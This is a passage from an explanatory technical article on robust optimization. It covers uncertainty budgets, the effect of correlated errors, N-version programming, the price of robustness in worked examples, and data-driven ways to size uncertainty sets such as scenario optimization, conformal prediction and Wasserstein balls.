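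The bound gives a probability for each new set of errors, while the aviation target is a rate per hour. A controller that encounters ten new sets of errors a second encounters 36,000 in an hour. To stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour, it needs a violation probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ for each set. For 100 terms, the simple bound then requires a budget of 79 instead of 64.

### What happens when errors share a cause

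Suppose the 100 equal terms in the earlier constraint fall into ten groups of ten, and the errors in each group always have the same sign, perhaps because they share a cause such as a supplier or a measuring instrument. Each term is still off by its full deviation in one direction or the other, and the constraint still has no slack beyond what the budget requires. Each individual error has the same distribution as before.

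With a budget of 24.3, the constraint fails if at least seven of the ten groups go the wrong way, because the excess is then at least 40. This happens with probability 176/1,024, or about 17%. If all 100 terms share one sign, the constraint fails half the time.

| How the signs are related | Violation at Γ = 24.3 | Violation at Γ = 59.5 | Slack needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.6% | about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 24.3 |
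| Ten groups of ten | 17% | 5.5% | 82 |
| One shared sign | 50% | 50% | 100 |

The middle column is the budget for the aviation target, a failure probability of one in a billion. With ten groups, the actual failure probability at that budget is about 5.5%. If the planner rounds the budget up to 60, it is still about 1.1%.

A common cause can matter even if it rarely operates. Suppose the signs are independent except on one occasion in a million, when some event pushes every term in the harmful direction. No budget below 100 can then bring the violation probability below one in a million. For very strict targets, the probability of such an event matters more than the calculation for ordinary errors.

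Even a weak correlation can make the budget too small. If every pair of coin-toss errors has a correlation of r, the variance of their sum is n + n(n − 1)r instead of n. Ten groups of ten correspond to an average correlation of only 0.09. At r = 0.01, which would be hard to detect in most data, the standard deviation for 100 terms rises from 10 to about 14. If the sum is roughly normal, the violation probability at a budget of 24.3 then rises from 0.75% to about 4%. For 2,000 terms, the standard deviation rises from 45 to 205, and the violation probability at a budget of 105 is about 30%. Constraints with many terms, where the √n rule predicts the largest savings, are therefore also the most sensitive to correlation.

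Bertsimas and colleagues give a bound that does not need independence. To guarantee a violation probability of ε, it requires a budget of at least n√(2 ln(1/ε)). For any ε below about 61%, this is more than n, so the planner has to protect against the full box. If the planner knows only how large the variances and correlations can be, another of their bounds limits the violation probability to at most the variance of the total error divided by the square of the slack. For 100 uncorrelated errors of +1 or −1 and a budget of 24.3, this gives 17% rather than 1%. They suggest extending their work with exponential bounds that depend explicitly on the amount of correlation.

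### Placing the budget on the sources

Bertsimas and Sim's version for common causes, in which the budget counts sources of error, restores the guarantee. With K independent sources, each coefficient is

a_j = ā_j + g_1jζ_1 + … + g_Kjζ_K,

where g_kj is the effect of source k on coefficient j when the source takes its extreme value. Source k can add at most |g_k1x_1 + … + g_knx_n| to the total. These K amounts replace the n separate amounts â_j|x_j| in the protection function, and the robust counterpart is still a linear program. Both probability bounds apply as before, with K in place of n.

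In the example with ten groups, K is 10 and the 1% budget is 8.2 sources. Each source moves ten terms, so the constraint needs slack of 82. This is more than three times the slack the planner would leave after wrongly treating the 100 terms as independent. With only ten sources, the 10⁻⁹ target allows no saving.

The model can also reduce the margin needed for protection. A source that raises some coefficients and lowers others may add little to this margin, because its effects cancel before the formula takes the absolute value. The optimizer can favour decisions that produce this cancellation, such as holding two shares that respond in opposite ways to the oil price.

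The truck with 90 crates and a moisture effect has 91 sources of error, so with a budget of 41, the simple bound on the probability of overload is at most one in 10,000. The bound holds only if the moisture error averages zero. Rain can only add weight, so the loader must include its average effect in the nominal weight and treat only the variation around that average as error.

The sources must still be independent. If the planner overlooks one, the model has the same weakness as the original. Estimating the effects g_kj from past data also adds sampling error.

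### Independently written programs

Engineers have made the same assumption of independence about software. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority output. With three versions, the system tolerates one wrong answer, so its fault budget is one. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two or more versions would fail together on about three inputs in a million.

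Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students' versions of a program came from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California at Irvine. The program, written for a simple anti-missile system, reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each of the 27 versions had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from every version.

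Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. They estimated that a million inputs correspond to about 20 years of operation. The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst was correct on 99.03%.

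If the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 inputs on which two or more versions fail. The researchers found 1,255, about 100 standard deviations too many. The discrepancy is greater for larger groups. Under independence, three or more versions would be expected to fail together on less than one of the million inputs, but they did so on 704, including two on which eight versions failed.

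Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults that the researchers had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so contact between students does not explain the pattern. They suggest that different people make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder.

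The experiment covered one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson state that the result may not extend to other programs, and that it does not show N-version programming to be useless. Several versions together can still be more reliable than one program, but less reliable than they would be if they failed independently. Some supporters of the method criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson accuse them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of misstating what it did. The subject is topical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, which raises the question of how often AI agents fail together.

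In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the low failure rates the strictest targets require, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace one. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about three billion hours without a failure, which would take more than 340,000 years on a single machine.

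### Counting failures instead

Some industries set a budget without assigning it a probability. Under the *N−1 rule*, operators run a power grid of N components so that it keeps working after the loss of any one of them, whether a line, a transformer or a generator. The budget is one failure, and the worst case is the most damaging single loss. After a loss, the operators adjust the grid so that it can survive the next one. The rule works well if failures are rare and far enough apart to leave time to adjust.

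A budget of one does not protect a grid against a cause that can disable several lines in one afternoon, as happened in Ohio on 14 August 2003. Within about 40 minutes, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and failed. The joint U.S.–Canada task force that investigated the blackout identified the utility's failure to control tree growth as the common cause. The alarm software in the utility's control room had stopped working, so the operators did not realize that the grid could no longer withstand another failure. The outages spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

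The rule for aircraft does not set a fixed number of failures that a design must survive. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, says that no single failure should prevent continued safe flight and landing. Designers should also assume further failures during the same flight, including hidden ones, unless they show that the combination is extremely improbable. Suppose two components each fail once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the probability that both happen in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰, and a designer with a threshold of 10⁻⁹ could leave out the combination. If a single cause, such as a burst pipe, disables both components once in ten million hours, the combination is about 1,000 times more likely and the aircraft has to survive it.

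## How much performance does robustness cost in practice?

Bertsimas and Sim measured the price of robustness in three experiments in the 2004 version of *The Price of Robustness*. Full protection worsened the objective value by between 5% and 8% in each. How much of this loss a smaller budget avoided depended heavily on the problem.

### Loading 200 items

The first problem is the 200-item loading problem that was also used to time the solver. The items have nominal weights of 20 to 29 and values of 16 to 77, and the total weight may not exceed 4,000. Each weight can be off by 10%.

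| Budget Γ | Bound on the violation probability | Value of the load | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 5,592 | 0 |
| 14.1 | 17.6% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 59.4 | 0.002% | 5,456 | 2.43% |
| 200 | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Under full protection, every item counts as 10% heavier, which has the same effect as cutting the capacity by 9.1%. The value falls by only 5.5% because the planner leaves behind the items that are worth least for their weight. A budget of 36.8 requires slack of roughly 100 units, or 2.6% of the capacity, and the value again falls by less than the capacity. A planner who accepts a violation probability of 0.57% avoids almost three quarters of the loss of value under full protection. Like all these bounds, the 0.57% figure relies on the errors being independent and symmetric.

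### A portfolio of 150 stocks

In the second problem, an investor divides one unit of money among 150 stocks with independent returns. The expected final value rises steadily from 1.15 for stock 1 to 1.20 for stock 150, but the possible deviation also rises, from 0.024 to 0.29. Bertsimas and Sim simulated each portfolio 10,000 times, with every stock ending at the top or bottom of its range.

| Budget Γ | Bound on the violation probability | Average value | Lowest value | Highest value |
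|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 1.200 | 0.911 | 1.489 |
| 10 | 23% | 1.178 | 1.108 | 1.262 |
| 20 | 6% | 1.168 | 1.125 | 1.223 |
| 40 | 0.07% | 1.168 | 1.125 | 1.223 |
| 45 | 0.02% | 1.150 | 1.127 | 1.174 |

Without protection, the investor puts everything into stock 150. As the budget Γ grows, the money spreads over more stocks. From Γ = 17, the portfolio contains all 150, with less money in the riskier ones so that each stock can lose the same amount. The portfolio stays the same until Γ reaches about 41, when all the money moves into stock 1.

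The jump occurs because the budget affects the two portfolios differently. The diversified portfolio has an expected value of 1.168, and each unit of budget lowers its guaranteed value by about 0.001. Stock 1 cannot fall below 1.127 at any budget. According to the formulas for the returns, the two guarantees are equal at a budget just above 40, and above that, stock 1's is higher.

By most other standards, stock 1 is the worse choice. Its average gain is 15.0% instead of 16.8%, and its standard deviation is nearly twice as large, while the lowest simulated value rises only from 1.125 to 1.127. The full box includes a simultaneous loss on all 150 stocks, so diversification does not improve the worst case.

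### PILOT4

The third problem is PILOT4, the linear program whose nominal solution failed under errors of 0.1%. Bertsimas and Sim let the coefficients that looked like measurements vary by up to 2%. Full protection worsened the objective value by 7.11%. Accepting a violation probability of up to 2.3% in each constraint reduced this loss only to 6.90%, and at 50% the loss was still 3.68%. Relaxing the protection therefore improved the objective value little unless the planner accepted a high risk of violation.

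Much of the difference from the loading problem comes from the number of uncertain terms, which is at most 29 in any PILOT4 constraint. For a violation probability of 2.3%, a constraint with 29 uncertain terms needs a budget Γ of about 12, and one with seven needs more than 6. A constraint with a single uncertain term is fully protected at Γ = 1.

Unequal terms reduce the saving further, because a budget covers the largest deviations first. The 50% bound corresponds to a budget of about one per constraint, and this first unit causes half the performance loss of full protection.

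### The cost of one more unit of budget

The slack that a constraint needs is only part of the explanation, since slack is expensive in some constraints and free in others. Bertsimas and Sim's rule for a small increase in the budget combines the two. If Z is the optimal value of a maximization problem,

change in Z per unit of Γ = −z\*q\*.

Here z\* is the optimal value of z in the robust counterpart. It equals the deviation that the next part of the budget would cover, and therefore the extra slack per unit of budget. The factor q\* is the constraint's *shadow price*, the amount by which Z would rise if the limit b were one unit higher.

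A slightly larger budget does not reduce performance if either factor, q\* or z\*, is zero. The factor q\* is zero if the constraint has room to spare at the optimum, and z\* is zero if the budget already covers every deviation that matters. Having many uncertain constraints therefore does not in itself cause a large performance loss. The loss comes from the few binding constraints where capacity is valuable and the next deviation is large.

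In the portfolio problem, the shadow price is 1, because each unit of slack lowers the guaranteed value by one unit. Between budgets of 17 and 40, z\* is about 0.001, so raising the budget by ten lowers the guaranteed value by about 1% of the money invested. After the jump to stock 1, z\* is zero.

The formula can also help a planner divide a total risk among several constraints. The union bound does not require equal shares, so the planner can accept more risk where z\*q\* is high and less where it is low. But the formula holds only for small changes. It does not apply to the loading problem, where each item is either loaded or not, and it could not have predicted the jump in the portfolio from the solution at Γ = 30.

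### Budgets that no longer change the decision

In the loading problem, only about 150 of the 200 items fit under full protection. Items that are not loaded cannot add weight, so raising the budget above the number of loaded items has no further effect.

*Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh, 2019) describes a case in which the decision stops changing but the calculated cost keeps rising. Its main example is a power system with an uncertain supply of wind. The operator pays for conventional generation and pays a penalty for any unused wind power, so the worst case is a large surplus of wind.

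Suppose ten wind farms are each expected to supply 10 MW but could supply 15. The conventional plants cannot run below a minimum output, which leaves room for 120 MW of wind. With a budget of four, four farms supply 15 MW and six supply 10, for a total of 120. With a budget of ten, the farms supply 150 MW and the operator has to turn away 30. The operating plan is the same in both cases, but with a budget of ten the worst-case cost includes the penalty for turning away 30 MW.

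Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh prove that the plan stops changing when wasting the uncertain resource costs at least as much as the most expensive alternative and a limit of the system already prevents any further use of the resource. They expect similar behaviour in inventory planning, where allowing for higher demand would not change the order once storing another unit costs more than running short.

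The proposed remedy is to remove from the uncertainty set the wind that the system can never use and apply the budget to what remains. At the full budget, both versions allow the same plans, so the lower worst-case cost comes only from leaving out a penalty that no plan could avoid. The model also lets planned wind use exceed the forecast, so it accounts for the cost of surplus wind but does not protect the operator against a shortage. A robust counterpart of the supply constraint would provide that protection.

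### Three ways to measure the cost

When the objective is uncertain, the price of robustness overstates the usual loss, because it compares the nominal optimum with a worst case. For example, the diversified portfolio at Γ = 40 guarantees a value 6.1% below the nominal optimum, but its average value is only 2.7% below. When only the constraints are uncertain, as in the loading problem, the robust plan gives up the full amount every time.

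Average realized performance is a second measure of the loss from robustness. A third, often called *regret*, is how much worse a decision performs than the best one the planner could have made knowing the actual data in advance.

An example in *Revisiting the use of Robust Optimization for optimal energy offering* (D'Andreagiovanni, Felici and Lacalandra, 2016) shows how much the three can differ. A power plant is off and can sell electricity during the next three hours. It must produce exactly 160 MWh in its first hour of operation and can then add at most 55 MWh per hour. The highest expected prices are €54, €55 and €61 per MWh, but all three could be €1 or €2 lower. The table gives the profit in euros for the best plan at each of the three price levels, calculated from the paper's figures.

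| Output in hours 1, 2 and 3 (MWh) | Highest prices | €1 lower | €2 lower | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160, 215, 270 | 1,498 | 853 | 208 | 853 | 464 |
| 0, 160, 215 | 1,395 | 1,020 | 645 | 1,020 | 103 |
| 0, 0, 160 | 992 | 832 | 672 | 832 | 506 |

Suppose the company takes the highest prices as nominal. The nominal plan is then the one in the top row, and full protection leads to the plan in the bottom row, which guarantees €672, 55% less than the nominal optimum of €1,498. If the three price levels are equally likely, full protection lowers average profit by only 2.5%. The cautious plan is optimal when prices are lowest, but it earns €506 less than the best plan when they are highest.

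With a budget of one, a single price can fall by the full €2, and the middle of the three plans has the best guarantee, €965. Choosing it costs 36% relative to the nominal optimum, but it earns about 20% more than the nominal plan on average and has by far the smallest regret. The nominal optimum is a misleading standard here because it assumes prices will be at their highest.

Ranking the plans by average regret gives the same order as ranking them by average profit, because the best profit available at each price level does not depend on the company's decision. The order can differ only if the planner uses the largest regret or the regret in a particular case.

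Regret can also come from the way a company uses robust solutions. D'Andreagiovanni and colleagues criticize an earlier method that solves the problem for many price ranges and merges the answers into a list of minimum selling prices for each hour. For example, if the actual prices over three hours are €54, €53 and €59, the market accepts the plant's offers for only the first and third hours. The company earns €544, but it could have earned €672 by keeping the plant off until the third hour.

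### Selling electricity in Italy

D'Andreagiovanni and colleagues tested budgets on real prices from the Italian electricity market in 2014. Their 15 generating units had capacities of about 100 to 1,250 MW. For each hour of the day, they used the average price over the previous 20 weekdays as the nominal price and the lowest as the worst case. They repeated the calculation without the lowest 10% or 20% of the prices, which made 45 instances.

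For each instance, they solved the problem with every whole-number budget from 0 to 24 hours. They offered the resulting output at a price of zero, so that the market would almost certainly accept it, and calculated the profit at the following week's actual prices. They repeated this for 24 periods and added up the profits.

The best positive budget was always between one and four hours. It raised profit by 6% to 319% compared with full protection, with a median gain of 32%. Compared with no protection, the median gain was about 6% and the largest was almost 20%, but in three instances profit was slightly lower.

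Measured by average profit, the price of robustness is negative when a robust plan earns more than the nominal plan. For a given output, profit rises linearly with price, so no robust plan can earn more on average than the plan that is optimal for the true average prices. The gains must therefore come from nominal prices that differed from the later averages, or from chance. Since the uncertainty set contained only price falls, a small budget worked much like a slightly lower forecast.

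The researchers also chose the best budget after seeing the profits in the test weeks. A company would have to choose it beforehand, so the reported gains are an upper limit on what it could have gained with a single budget all year. The losses from full protection are much larger and less likely to result from this selection, especially where full protection earned less than a quarter of the best profit.

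### Choosing routes in Chicago

Which type of uncertainty set looks best also depends on how performance is measured. In their test on Chicago traffic, Dokka and Goerigk compared average travel times, worst travel times, and the average of the slowest 5% of times. They warn against judging by the average alone, because a planner could then optimize for average traffic and ignore robustness.

Separate intervals for each road gave the best worst-case times but poor averages. In comparisons of average and worst-case times, ellipsoids did slightly better than the *permutohull*, a set built from weighted mixtures of the observed traffic conditions. The permutohull often did better when the slowest 5% of times replaced the single worst time.

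Larger intervals gave no general protection against slow trips. The best routes from small intervals were faster than every route from larger ones, both on average and in the slowest 5% of cases.

Dokka and Goerigk also ranked all 120 combinations of set and size for each trip and traffic condition, which resembles a comparison in hindsight. The average ranks closely followed the average travel times, much as average regret follows average profit. They judged the routes on 96 traffic conditions, half of which they had also used to build the sets, so the test gives limited evidence about how the routes would perform on another day.

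### Solver error and the price of robustness

A reported loss can also come from the algorithm. Shao (2026), in *A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing*, studies a company that picks each product's price from a short list to maximize expected revenue. Its overall profit margin must stay above a minimum even if demand for up to Γ products differs from the forecast. Shao fixes z, as in the method for uncertain costs, and solves a simpler selection problem for each value of z that could matter.

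Shao tested a fast approximate method on 45 artificial instances with 12 to 30 products, eight possible prices per product and demand uncertain by 10%. Its solutions earned at most 0.108% less revenue than the exact robust optimum, with a median gap of 0.008%. These gaps measure the revenue lost to approximation, not to robustness, because both solutions satisfy the same robust constraint. Shao reports no comparison with the nominal optimum.

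Optimality gaps matter when the price of robustness is small. In the loading problem, a budget of 36.8 lowered the optimal value by 1.54%. If a solver had stopped within 1% of the optimum on both the nominal and the robust problem, the measured loss could have been between about 0.6% and 2.5%. A gap of 0.1% would have left the result almost unchanged.

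## How can data set the size of the uncertainty set?

The formulas for the budget Γ require known interval widths and independent errors. A planner often has only a record of past values and must get both the intervals and the budget from it. Researchers have studied budgeted sets for more than 20 years, but Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng write in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) that it is still largely unknown how to build them from data in a principled way. They propose a method for problems with uncertain costs.

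### Fitting a budgeted set to recorded costs

Suppose a planner has recorded the travel time on every road on N past days and wants the route whose longest travel time over those days is as short as possible. Finding that route is NP-hard, so Fairbrother and colleagues replace the recorded days with a budgeted set, which is easier to handle, and calculate how much worse the resulting decision can be.

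The guarantee uses two scaling factors, α and β. Compared item by item, every list of costs in the budgeted set must be at most α times some weighted average of the recorded lists, and every recorded list must be at most β times some list in the budgeted set. If α is large, the set contains combinations far worse than the data, and if β is large, it leaves out some of the bad days.

Let x′ be the best decision for the budgeted set and x\* the best for the recorded days. If decisions cannot be negative, then

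worst recorded cost of x′ ≤ β × (worst cost of x′ over the budgeted set)
≤ β × (worst cost of x\* over the budgeted set)
≤ αβ × (worst recorded cost of x\*).

The middle step holds because no decision does better than x′ on the budgeted set. In the researchers' illustration, α is 1.18 and β is 1.32, so the worst recorded cost of x′ is at most 1.56 times the lowest possible. This factor applies to every problem with these costs, whether the planner is choosing a route or a set of projects.

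A small case with three roads illustrates α. On one day, roads A and B each have a delay of 1 and road C has none. On another day, only C has a delay of 1. An obvious set starts each road at its lowest recorded delay, lets it rise to its highest, and uses Γ = 2 to cover both days. Then β is 1, but α is 2 because the set also allows A and C to be delayed together, which never happened. A better set starts A and B at ½ and C at 0, and lets the delays rise by 1 in total. This set still covers both days and improves the guarantee from 2 to 1.5.

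Calculating β takes one linear program per recorded list. Calculating α is NP-hard in general but takes polynomial time if either N or Γ is fixed. Finding the best possible set is even harder. With only three costs and at most 40 recorded lists, the exact method sometimes failed to finish within two hours. The obvious construction from the road example, which Fairbrother and colleagues call the outer heuristic, took at most 21 seconds with 100 costs and 100 lists. Its guarantee is never worse than N. A more elaborate search improved the guarantee by less than 0.5% and took about 400 seconds per instance.

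In 500 artificial data sets with ten costs and 50 lists each, the outer heuristic led to nearly optimal decisions, many exactly optimal. The correlation between the guarantee and the actual result was only 0.33, so the guarantee is a weak guide to which set performs best. The study also added 300 to every artificial cost, which brings such ratios closer to 1. On real traffic data from Chicago, with 1,318 road links, the outer heuristic again gave better guarantees than a random search. The study does not compare budgeted sets with ellipsoids, which did better in Dokka and Goerigk's Chicago test.

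The factor αβ applies only to the recorded days. It gives no probability for a new day, and a traffic jam worse than any in the record can exceed the bound.

### How many tests a small risk requires

A claim about new cases needs an assumption that connects them to the old ones. The simplest assumption is that all cases are independent and come from the same conditions. If a system fails in a fraction ε of cases, it passes N tests in a row with probability (1 − ε)^N. This falls below 5% once N reaches about 3/ε, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After that many tests without a failure, an engineer can claim a failure rate below ε with 95% confidence.

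This takes 299 tests for a rate of 1% and three million for a rate of one in a million. A single failure among those three million raises the requirement to 4.7 million. Butler and Finelli's figure of three billion hours for aviation comes from the same rule. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of tests only from 3/ε to 4.6/ε.

The rule can also set a margin. If a planner sets it to the largest error in N past cases, then, again with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new error exceeds it with probability at most ε. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, derive this as the simplest case of a more general method.

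### The scenario approach

In the *scenario approach*, the planner collects N independent samples of the uncertain data, from measurements or a simulator, and finds the best decision that satisfies the constraints for every sample. The samples take the place of the uncertainty set. The guarantee concerns the violation probability V for a new sample. If the problem is convex and has d decision variables, then V is at most ε with a confidence of at least

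1 − [C(N, 0)(1 − ε)^N + C(N, 1)ε(1 − ε)^(N−1) + … + C(N, d−1)ε^(d−1)(1 − ε)^(N−d+1)].

The bracket is the probability that a system with failure rate ε would fail fewer than d times in N tests. Fitting d variables to the data therefore requires as many samples as allowing d − 1 failures in an ordinary test. A simpler formula that always gives enough samples is

N ≥ (2/ε)(d − 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where δ is the accepted probability that the claim about V is wrong. The table uses the exact expression with δ = 5%.

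| What the data determine | Samples needed | For ε = 1% | For ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One margin, at the largest value | 3.0/ε | 299 | 3.0 million |
| One margin, at the second-largest value | 4.7/ε | 473 | 4.7 million |
| Five decision variables | 9.2/ε | 913 | 9.2 million |
| 150 decision variables | 171/ε | about 17,000 | 171 million |

The last row applies to Bertsimas and Sim's portfolio of 150 stocks. An investor who wants a guaranteed daily return that fails on at most 1% of days would need about 17,000 days of data, or nearly 70 years of trading. The formula does not depend on the distribution of returns, but it requires that distribution to stay the same throughout, which is hard to believe over 70 years.

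The solution often depends on fewer than d of the samples. Analysts can count the samples needed to reproduce it, then calculate a tighter bound using a theory that allows for this count. *Scen-Opt* (2026) is a software toolbox for such calculations. For non-convex problems, counting these samples can take a lot of computation. According to *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026), samples that do not limit the solution directly may still matter, so finding them can mean removing samples one at a time and re-solving the problem each time.

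The theory can also size an explicit uncertainty set. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) start from an approximate model of a machine and add uncertainty to its starting state and inputs, which include disturbances and measurement noise. They then use a linear program to find the smallest uncertainties with which the model could have produced every recorded run. The program has many auxiliary variables, but they prove that only the scaling factors of the uncertainties count towards d.

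Their pendulum model has five such factors. With 500 recorded runs, the model can reproduce a new run with a probability of at least 95%, with confidence above 99.9999%. Raising that probability to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. If engineers choose test runs that push the machine unusually hard, the guarantee applies to new runs chosen the same way, not to normal operation.

### Conformal prediction

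*Conformal prediction* ranks past errors to decide how large a set must be. In the common version that *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) describes, the analyst splits the data in two and trains a predictive model on one part. The analyst then scores each of the m cases in the other part, the calibration data, by how badly the outcome fits the prediction. The analyst sorts these scores and takes the one at position (1 − δ)(m + 1), rounded up. The set includes every outcome with a score no higher than that.

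With 99 calibration cases and δ = 5%, this is the 95th smallest score. A new case is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so its score has a 5% chance of being among the five largest. The argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning every order of the cases is equally likely. Independent cases from the same conditions meet this requirement, but a trend over time violates it.

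To set a budget for the truck, the loader can compare the true weights of 100 crates with their labels on each of 99 earlier days. For each day, the loader adds up the excess weight of the crates that are heavier than labelled, in units of 5 kg. The 95th smallest total becomes the budget, Γ. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over ±5 kg, the budget is about 30, which allows 97 crates. If one day in ten is wet and every crate is then 3 kg too heavy, the total for each wet day is 60 units. The budget rises to 60 and the load falls to 94 crates.

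If no crate is off by more than 5 kg, a load that is safe for this budget has at most a 5% chance of being overweight on a new day. The errors within a day can depend on each other in any way, because the method ranks whole days. If the loader knew that the errors were independent and symmetric, the binomial bound would give a smaller budget, about 17.5, for the same risk.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the loader might have collected. O'Sullivan and colleagues give the distribution of the actual risk, which implies that with 99 calibration days there is a 44% chance that the risk exceeds 5%. Using the 98th smallest total instead of the 95th gives 96% confidence that the risk is at most 5%. Even if the average is right, the risk can be higher on some kinds of day than on others.

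Very small risks again require very large samples. For a risk of one in a million, the analyst needs at least 999,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the ranking, so the set has to include every possible outcome and the guarantee becomes trivial.

Recent work chooses the shape of the uncertainty set as well as calibrating its size. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* fits the shape to the decision problem, while *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) first selects which directions of uncertainty to keep, then calibrates the radius on held-out data.

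### The radius of a Wasserstein ball

*Distributionally robust optimization* protects against a set of probability distributions instead of a set of values. The planner starts with the *empirical distribution*, which gives each of N recorded values a probability of 1/N, and adds all distributions within some distance R of it. This distance is often the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, moving 10% of the probability by 5 kg gives a distance of 0.5 kg.

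The planner then chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case expected cost over this *Wasserstein ball*. If the cost changes by at most L per unit change in the data, the worst-case expected cost is at most LR above the average over the records. Larger values of R therefore give more cautious decisions.

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) sets out the standard rule for choosing R. It assumes independent samples from a light-tailed distribution, so that for some a > 1 the average of exp(‖ξ‖^a) is finite, where ‖ξ‖ is the size of the uncertain data. For k uncertain quantities and a large enough N, the radius is

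R = [ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N)]^(1/max(k, 2)).

Here β is the accepted probability that the ball does not contain the true distribution, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. With probability at least 1 − β, the calculated worst-case cost is an upper bound on the true expected cost. The guarantee is for an average, so by itself it does not limit how often a constraint fails.

Because of the exponent, the rule requires far more data when there are many uncertain quantities. Halving the radius takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much data with ten uncertain quantities, and about 10³⁰ times as much with 100 crates. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) finds a similar dependence for a standard type of controller. It also shows that, if the radius is small, the extra cost over a controller that knows the true distribution grows at most in proportion to the radius.

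The constants are another difficulty because they depend on the unknown distribution. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) states that certified radii can be overly conservative, and that the guarantee no longer follows if the planner picks the radius by a rule of thumb. *Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems* (2026) derives a certified radius for a controller but notes that it may be too conservative in practice. A planner may therefore have to give up the guarantee to get a radius small enough to be useful.

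### Removing only what the data contradict

*Set-membership identification* works without probabilities. The engineer starts with a set of possible models and a limit on the noise, then keeps every model that could have produced the measurements with noise within that limit.

Suppose a heater warms a room by θ degrees per kilowatt, where θ is between 1 and 3, and each measurement is off by at most 0.5 degrees. At 1 kW, the measured rise is 2.2 degrees, so θ lies between 1.7 and 2.7. At 2 kW, the measured rise is 3.8 degrees, so 2θ lies between 3.3 and 4.3, and θ between 1.65 and 2.15. Only values from 1.7 to 2.15 agree with both measurements.

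If the noise limit and the starting range are correct, the true value always stays in the range. The errors need not be independent and can even share a cause, as long as they stay within the limit. However, the range may shrink slowly or not at all. If the heater always runs at 1 kW and the noise is zero every time, the range stays one degree per kilowatt wide even after a million measurements, whereas averaging measurements with independent errors would keep improving the estimate.

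If the assumed noise limit is too low, the engineer can rule out the true value. Suppose θ is 2 and the first measurement, at 1 kW, is 0.8 degrees too high. The engineer then keeps only values from 2.3 to 3. A later reading of 4 degrees at 2 kW allows only values from 1.75 to 2.25, so no value fits both measurements. An empty set proves that some assumption is wrong, but the assumptions can also be wrong when the set is not empty. The method also fails if θ changes as the heater ages, unless the engineer allows for the change.

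Adaptive versions of *model predictive control* use this method during operation. The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) describes a controller for linear systems that removes contradicted models from the set after every step. Dey and Bhasin prove that each new set lies inside the previous one and still contains the true model, provided the disturbance stays within its assumed limit. As the set shrinks, the controller needs a smaller safety margin, called a tube, around its planned path.

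When the controller updates its plan to match a better estimate, the new planning problem may have no solution. Dey and Bhasin's controller then returns to its previous estimate and, if necessary, enlarges the set to include it. *Robust adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes* (Buerger and Cannon, 2026) extends this kind of adaptive control to nonlinear systems. Its controller can use any estimation method that produces shrinking sets which always contain the true parameters.

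Ghiasi, Kiumarsi and Modares (2025), in *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes*, also refine the disturbance set. They start with a deliberately large set and discard disturbances that would contradict the measurements or known physical limits. This makes the controller less cautious without requiring an accurate disturbance limit in advance, but the first set must still contain the real disturbances.

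### Choosing the budget after seeing the result

A planner who finds that a budget worsens the objective value too much can legitimately try a smaller one, as long as they restate the risk. For 100 independent terms, lowering Γ from 24.3 to 15 raises the binomial bound on that risk from 1% to about 8%, so it would be false to keep quoting 1%. The new figure is valid if the planner looked only at the objective value and not at the actual errors.

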